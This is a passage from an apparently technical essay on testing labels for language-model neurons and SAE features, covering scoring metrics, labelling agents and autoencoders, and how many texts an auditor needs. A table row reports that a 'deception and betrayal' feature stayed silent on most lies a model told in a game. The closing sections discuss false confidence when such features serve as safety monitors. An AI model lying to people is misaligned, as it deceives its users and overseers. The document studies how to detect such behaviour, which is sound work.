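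McCann argues that features can share a label even if every label is fully accurate. The audit of GPT-2 neurons uses a strict standard, under which a unit must activate on every text that fits its label and on no others. By that standard, two features can share an accurate label only if they fire on exactly the same texts. If two features called "plural nouns" fire on different texts, the label must be wrong about at least one of them. This seems to be common, since the annotators describe some "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, others in scientific writing, and others as predicting "are" or "were". Much of the overlap may therefore come from labels that are too broad, even though the annotators had the detail to make them narrower.

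The discrimination score that McCann proposes tests for such detail. For a feature $f$, it takes the $k$ other features that fire on the most similar set of texts. For each of these neighbours $g$, it pairs a text $t^+$ that activates only $f$ with a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$. A scorer reads the label $E$ and estimates the probability $J$ that each text activates $f$. The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher estimate, averaged over the neighbours:

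$$S=\frac1k\sum_g \Pr\big[J(t^+,E)>J(t^-,E)\big]$$

Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in news reports. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts, so the scorer should be right about half the time. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should nearly always be right. The neighbours supply close negatives, meaning similar texts on which $f$ does not fire, which ordinary detection tests usually lack.

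McCann hasn't tried the score on real features. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much computation as a detection test. It also can't be computed for neighbours that fire on exactly the same texts, or when every text that activates $f$ also activates $g$. A version that needs less computation divides the detection score by the number of features sharing the label. I wouldn't use this version, because it would cut the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label to about a hundredth, and adding a meaningless number to the label would restore the score.

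### Scores that hardly change when the label gets worse

Oikarinen and colleagues tested a more basic requirement, that a score should fall when a correct label is made worse. Their extra-labels test, which exposed the weakness of simulation scoring, imitates a label that is too broad by doubling the number of inputs that count as fitting the label. Their missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by removing a random half of the fitting inputs. They recorded how often each score fell noticeably.

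An invented example shows why the choice of score matters. A unit activates on ten of 1,000 texts, and the correct label fits only those ten, so every score starts at 1. In the missing-labels test, the label fits only five of the ten. In the extra-labels test, it fits all ten plus ten other texts.

| Score | Half missing, invented case | Real units whose score fell | Ten extra, invented case | Real units whose score fell |
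|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 98.7% | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 45.7% | 0.50 | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 23.8% | 0.99 | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 98.7% | 0.995 | 53.7% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 0.67 | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 99.4% | 0.70 | 99.9% |

Accuracy stays high in both tests because most texts neither fit the label nor activate the unit. Recall is not affected by texts that fit the label but don't activate the unit, and precision is not affected by texts that activate the unit but don't fit the label. Balanced accuracy, which detection and fuzzing use, falls when a label is too narrow but hardly changes when it is too broad.

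The problem is worse for units that are rarely active. If a unit activates on a share $p$ of all texts, doubling the number that fit lowers balanced accuracy by only

$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

This is about 0.056 for a unit that activates on 10% of texts and 0.00005 for one that activates on one text in 10,000, as many SAE features do. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of texts that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either). Two others gave mixed results. AUC, which Heap and colleagues used for fuzzing, failed the extra-labels test.

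Real labels usually go wrong in some systematic way rather than at random. Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results with a systematic error, when they replaced the correct concept with a real broader category. They also tested the scores on units whose meaning they knew, such as the outputs of an image classifier, and checked whether correct labels ranked above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, the correlation score reached 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 on samples where half the items were top examples.

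Correlation passes both tests, but this result depends on sampling texts uniformly. If a feature activates on one text in 10,000, a uniform sample of 1,000 texts has about a 90% chance of containing none that activate it. Researchers add top examples to avoid this, which makes the sample non-uniform. Passing both tests is also only a minimum requirement for a score. The correct label for the "trainers" detector in an untrained network would get a perfect F1.

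### What a high score does establish

A detection score still puts limits on how bad a label can be. Because it averages the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects, and neither can exceed 1, a score of $s$ implies

$$\text{recall}\ge 2s-1, \qquad \frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{fits})}{P(\text{active})}\gtrsim\frac{1}{2(1-s)}$$

for a feature that rarely fires. The second limit says how much more likely a text that fits the label is to activate the feature than an average text.

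A label that scores 0.95 covers at least 90% of the activating texts, and a text that fits it is at least about ten times as likely as average to activate the feature. But if the feature activates on only one text in 1,000, that probability can be as low as 1%. A label that covers 90% of the activating texts and no others would also score 0.95, even though every text that fits it activates the feature. Because both labels get the same score, it would help if researchers separately published the share of activating texts that fit the label and the share of other texts that do.

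These limits assume that the scorer applies the label correctly and that the test is large enough that chance has little effect. They also apply only to texts like those in the test. If all the activating texts came from the feature's strongest activations, the score does not show whether the label fits weaker ones.

The median label in Paulo and colleagues' main setting has a detection score of 0.74. By the same formulas, this guarantees only that the label has a recall of at least 48% and that a text matching it is at least about 1.9 times as likely as average to activate the feature. Many labels will be much better than that, but you can't tell which ones from the score alone.

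## What the cases share, and how to test a label before relying on it

Most of the wrong labels below fit the texts they were based on. Their faults appeared when someone tried other texts or checked how the unit affects the output. An asterisk marks a label that a labeller would probably have written, and the rest come from real labels.

| Label | What the unit did | Main cause | What exposed it |
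|---|---|---|---|
| "Days of the week" (GPT-2 XL neuron) | Also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and missed some days | The unit responds to several things | New sentences and a search of ordinary text |
| "Buffers" | Also fired on "buff" and "Buffy" | Evidence from top examples only | Weaker examples |
| "Careful examination of records" | Fired on texts in which an expert found no pattern | Probably the unit | An expert's reading of the texts |
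| "Words starting with S"* | Silent on "short" | The unit (feature absorption) | Words with known first letters |
| "Song titles"* (BERT neuron) | Had different top sentences in every dataset | Evidence from one dataset | Other datasets |
| "Diseases and conditions" | Silent on a Serbian sentence about infectious diseases | The unit | The same sentences in several languages |
| "Step-by-step reasoning"* | Fired on "First, I need to" before someone wiped a table | Evidence in which reasoning and the phrase occur together | The phrase without reasoning, and reasoning without the phrase |
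| "Deception and betrayal" | Silent on most of a model's lies | Unclear | Lies told in a game |
| A description of input patterns (feature 11) | Anticipates words about applications | Evidence from inputs only | Experts who could also steer the model |
| "Nouns denoting people who train others" | Fired on "trainers" in any sense | The labeller | Labelling a network that had learned nothing |
| "So far", "thus far" or "to date" | Probably fires on all three | The scorer, which gave the label only 59% | A narrower label that scored 97.5% |

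### When a better labeller would help

The cases differ most in whether a better labeller would have avoided the error. A better labeller would have got "trainers" right, because the snippets already showed that the word was all they had in common. For "buffers" and "step-by-step reasoning", the snippets fitted the wrong label as well as the right one, so avoiding the error would have taken different snippets. No short label would have been right for the "S" feature or the disease feature, because their gaps follow no rule that a reader could guess, so anyone using these features needs a list of the gaps. The "so far" label was probably fine, and a better labeller would have received the same poor score.

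*SAEExplainer* used Han and colleagues' test of labels on new sentences. Across six layers of three models, the success rate averaged 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and 43% for labels by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The better labeller made a large difference, but more than half of the texts still failed.

### Weaker examples and new texts

The tests below are ordered roughly from least work to most. They all treat a label as a claim that evidence could show to be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets this standard for any claim about a model's internals. A label such as "words in various contexts" can't meet the standard, because no text would count against the label. An auditor should first reword a vague label until two people would agree on which texts fit.

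The easiest test is to read examples from all activation levels. The auditor divides the feature's range into four bands, reads several texts from each and notes where the label stops fitting. If it fits only the top band, the auditor can ignore weaker activations or look for a second meaning. Five texts per band may not be enough. If a second meaning makes up a fifth of a band, a random sample of five texts has a 33% chance of missing it, compared with about 1% for a sample of twenty. Because every sampled text activates the feature, this test can't find texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

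Ten or twenty varied new texts that fit a label can show whether it predicts when the feature activates. GPT-5 labeled the feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to "Hates" in film titles as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A test sentence about an analyst who checks some figures, signs a report and sends it off contains three such verbs, but the feature's activation was zero. The label from *SAEExplainer* described titles of films that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing three invented titles, including *The Dog Hates Mondays*, produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's stored examples.

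One sentence that contains three verbs and doesn't activate the feature is strong evidence against the label about verbs. The sentence with the film titles is weaker evidence for the other label, because the word "Hates" might activate the feature wherever it appears. Testing the feature on *The Dog Loves Mondays* and on a newspaper headline containing "Hates" would help settle that.

This kind of test favours labels that are too narrow, so the auditor should ask the writer for unusual examples or use a second writer. It also doesn't distinguish a label that is too broad from a feature with gaps.

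### FADE's four measures

*FADE*, by Puri and colleagues, combines the test on new texts with three others, which makes it easier to tell why a label scores low. Its four measures are clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

Clarity rescales the AUC that PRISM uses. With $a_c$ for the unit's activations on texts written from the label and $a_n$ for those on random texts, it is

$$\text{clarity}=\big|\,2\Pr(a_c>a_n)-1\,\big|$$

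A score of 0 means neither kind of text tends to activate the unit more, and 1 means one kind always does. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that becomes less active when a concept is present can also score high.

As in PRISM, the formula gives no credit for ties. Here an SAE feature that is silent on every text would get $|0-1|=1$, the highest possible score. Counting each tie as half a win avoids this. If a feature then fires on a share $s$ of the texts written from its label and on none of the random ones, its clarity is

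$$2\Big(s+\frac{1-s}{2}\Big)-1=s$$

which is simply the share of new texts that activate it.

Responsiveness uses real texts. Puri and colleagues take some from the top of the unit's activation range and some from lower levels, and GPT-4o mini rates whether each expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. They drop the partial cases and apply the same formula to the other two groups. A high score means texts with the concept activate the unit more strongly than texts without it.

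Purity uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations are reserved for the concept. It is the average precision:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall when only the $j$ most strongly activating texts count as positive. Suppose the label is "belts" and four texts, from strongest to weakest activation, are about belts, trains, belts and weather. Precision is 1 at the first text about belts and 2/3 at the second, so purity is their average, 0.83.

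Faithfulness measures the effect on the output. The researchers let the model continue random texts with the unit set to zero and then at several other strengths, and a language model judges how many continuations contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share at zero and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength,

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10% of continuations at strength zero and in 55% at the best strength, the score is 0.5. Taking the best of several strengths raises the score slightly, since one of them may do better by chance.

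Different faults lower different scores. One feature reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity. Another feature's label was too broad, and its responsiveness and purity were low. A label can have such faults and still score well on a single measure. Puri and colleagues examined labels with high simulation scores for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found that many had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

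None of the four measures tests specifically for gaps. If a feature labeled "words starting with S" doesn't respond to "short", the label's clarity score would drop only if the writer happened to use that word.

### Close negatives and competing explanations

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use sentence similarity to find close negatives, which are sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it. They report that testing labels on these sentences exposes biases in existing labelling methods. McCann's proposed discrimination score uses the same idea, with negatives that activate neighbouring features.

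They also split each label into separate components, instead of using one phrase, and refined it over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. They report that both changes improved the labels. For the invented neuron that responds to chess and knitting, the components could be "chess moves" and "knitting instructions". An auditor could then test each against its own close negatives, such as texts about draughts and sewing patterns. An auditor with a single label such as "abbreviated instructions" would not have this starting point.

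The similarity measure limits what close negatives can show. For the feature that responds to "ib", a measure based on meaning would find texts about other computer companies, but probably not the words "ribbon" and "Gibraltar". Searching for shared letters and phrases as well takes little effort. One close negative that clearly fits the label is enough to show that the label doesn't match the feature, but several are needed to see why. If these texts have something in common, a narrower label may solve the problem. If they don't, the feature probably responds to what the label describes but misses some instances.

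Texts that separate a concept from its usual words test a specific competing explanation. Lee and colleagues give an example in which every doctor in a small set of translations is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could then be responding to "doctor" or to "male". Responding to "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession, while responding to "male" would be harmless. Sentences about a female doctor and a male teacher would show which one the neuron responds to.

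This test covers only explanations someone has thought of. For example, a feature labeled "reasoning" might not activate on "First, I need to" but still activate on first-person narration.

### Other languages, similar features and interventions

Testing a label in other languages and kinds of text takes more work because someone has to collect or check the material. Translations of the same texts, like Karne's, work best. The format matters too. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A successful test on English chats is therefore not evidence that the label holds for Serbian chats or English web pages.

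The next test, which exposed the two "sta" features, compares the chosen feature with others that have similar directions or labels. To catch absorption, the auditor should also list the features that fire on texts where the chosen one unexpectedly does not.

*SAEExplainer* also measured how often features with dissimilar directions received similar labels, using 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for *SAEExplainer*'s own. In one case, "technical terms related to web development and design" became a more specific label about HTML and CSS styling. Distinctive labels make features easier to search, but they may not be more accurate, because a wrong detail also makes a label distinctive.

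Intervention usually takes more work than the other tests, because the model has to generate many texts and someone has to judge them. The auditor suppresses and amplifies the feature at several strengths, does the same with random features, and checks whether the output changes as the label suggests. The auditor should also include prompts unrelated to the label, because Lee and colleagues note that many interventions affect several behaviours at once. They add that the same intervention may not have the same effect on similar inputs, and that several different features can appear to influence one behaviour. A successful intervention shows that the feature can produce an effect, but not that the feature fires whenever the model produces that effect on its own.

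### Labellers that run their own tests

Some of these tests can be part of labelling. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 reads ten top examples and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence and receives the feature's activation on that sentence. Depending on the result, it accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label, so a feature with two meanings can get a label with two parts.

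One feature in Gemma 2 2B had a label about locks and other ways of coordinating parallel parts of a program. The agent confirmed that the feature fires on such code in several programming languages. It also tried "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature, and added to the label that ordinary uses of "lock" are excluded. Without that addition, a reader would have to guess whether the feature fires on those uses too.

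The agent's labels roughly doubled the success rate on new sentences, a test very similar to the agent's own procedure. The average correlation between predicted and real activations rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. Neither Han and colleagues' test nor the agent's procedure ensures that a label covers everything the feature responds to. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which used a weaker model, did not improve results on detection or fuzzing.

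*SAEExplainer* uses test results to train the labeller. The labeller is a copy of the model under study, and it receives the feature's direction in its own internal activity instead of example texts. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts based on each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest feature activation that any of its texts produces. Training teaches the labeller to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to a plausible one that scored clearly lower. The whole process runs twice.

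The three stages produced different labels for one feature. After imitation alone, the label was about naval ships and their specifications, and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. After the first round of feedback, the label mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts activated the feature strongly. The final label added the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of the texts did. Across the six layers, the finished labeller's success rate averaged 49%, compared with 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

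Feedback from activations therefore seems to reduce one common error, labels that are too broad. But the way *SAEExplainer* scores candidates may encourage another, labels that list several possible triggers. Only the best text counts, so a label can score higher by listing more triggers, as long as one of them works. One of its labels names the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular file, the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". The test sentence contained nearly all of these and activated the feature very strongly, but a reader can't tell which of them mattered. Removing one item at a time from the sentence would show which did.

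### Labellers that read the direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models to write a label from a feature's direction, but without feedback from activations. They trained on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels, filtered for quality. For held-out features sampled from the whole dictionary at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, their best labeller agreed with Neuronpedia 52–56% of the time. At layer 53, agreement was only about 25%, though that labeller had half as many training examples.

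Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show which label is right, and warn that the labeller may reproduce errors in its training labels. In some selected cases, its labels were better than the ones it was trained on. One feature consistently fires most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia described it as lasting or eternal states, while the labeller produced "forever". Another feature fires most strongly on "lively" in texts about debates, music and places. The labeller's "lively atmosphere" is closer than Neuronpedia's "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but it still describes a concept rather than the word.

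A labeller also can't learn everything about a feature from its direction, because the encoder determines when the feature fires. For example, a labeller who looked only at the direction of the "S" feature couldn't tell that the feature doesn't fire on "short".

Natural language autoencoders avoid training on existing labels altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns the model's activity $h$ for a token into a text $z$, and the other turns the text back into an approximation $R(z)$. Training minimises the average of

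$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2$$

so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activity. The reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance.

Some statements in these texts are still false. For a passage about a dynasty, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They also took an explanation of a model that was about to write a rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations. This worked about half the time, so the explanation did reflect something the model used.

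These results concern the model's whole activity at a token. Neuronpedia instead gives such a system a single feature's direction, a kind of input it wasn't trained on. A single direction also has no neighbouring tokens to compare, so readers lose one of the best ways to spot false details. Labels from directions take little compute to produce and don't depend on a choice of snippets, so they are useful for checking other labels. But so far there is less evidence that they reduce errors than there is for labels tested against activations.

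### How many texts an auditor needs

Suppose that an auditor searches for "fraud", finds 20 features and wants to use them as an alarm that goes off when any of them fires. The auditor collects 60 messages about fraud, and the alarm catches them all. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in 60 independent messages is $(1-m)^{60}$. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which this chance is 5%:

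$$(1-m)^{60}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%$$

With one miss in 60, the bound would be 7.7%, and with three it would be 12.4%. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would need 299 messages without a miss. A single miss is no reason to reject the alarm, because an alarm with a true miss rate of only 1% would still miss at least one of 60 messages about 45% of the time.

The auditor may instead want to know which of the 20 features would work alone. One run of the model gives the activations of all 20, so the same 60 texts can test them all if they are supposed to detect the same thing. If each label names something different, the auditor needs 60 texts per feature, or 1,200 in total. Testing many features also makes it more likely that an unreliable one passes by chance. If all 20 missed 5% of their texts, each would have a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 without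 a miss. Assuming independent results, the chance that at least one did so would be about 61%. With 117 texts per feature, that chance falls below 5%.

The bound applies only to messages like the 60 in the test. If 12 of those messages are about each of five topics (invoices, insurance, investments, identity theft and online shopping), the bound for each topic alone is 22%. Lowering it to 5% for every topic would take 59 messages per topic, or 295 in all. Sixty rewordings of the same message would provide little more evidence than one message.

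For a kind of fraud that isn't in the test, there is no bound at all. Suppose that a tenth of real cases are in a language on which all 20 features are silent. The alarm could pass the test with a bound of 4.9% and still miss

$$0.9\times4.9\%+10\%\approx14\%$$

of the real cases. More messages of the original kinds would reduce only the first part.

### Matching the tests to the use

Labels need the least testing when they are used to explore a model. Reading examples from all activation levels and trying a few new texts will remove the worst labels, and later work should expose the others. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, explanations from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead and found faulty training data, in which the prompts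 had been translated into English but the answers had not. They could confirm the lead from the data even if some details in the explanations were false.

When a feature will be used for steering, the auditor should start with the intervention, despite the resources it takes, because a feature that detects a concept well may not steer well. The tests on activating texts then mainly help predict side effects, because a second meaning found in the weakly activating examples may also appear in the steered output.

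A label needs the most testing when an auditor takes an inactive feature as evidence that what the label describes is absent. The auditor needs known cases of every kind that matters, in the languages and formats the model will encounter, and should examine each case the feature misses as well as counting the misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability for AI safety, and an inactive feature with a convincing label can easily create such confidence. The known cases should come from a source other than the labeller, which may itself be untrustworthy.

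False alarms also add up. If each of the 20 "fraud" features fires on 0.5% of harmless messages, independently of the others, the alarm will go off for $1-0.995^{20}\approx 9.5\%$ of them. Removing the worst features to reduce that figure changes the alarm, so the auditor has to measure its miss rate again on messages that weren't used to choose which features to remove.
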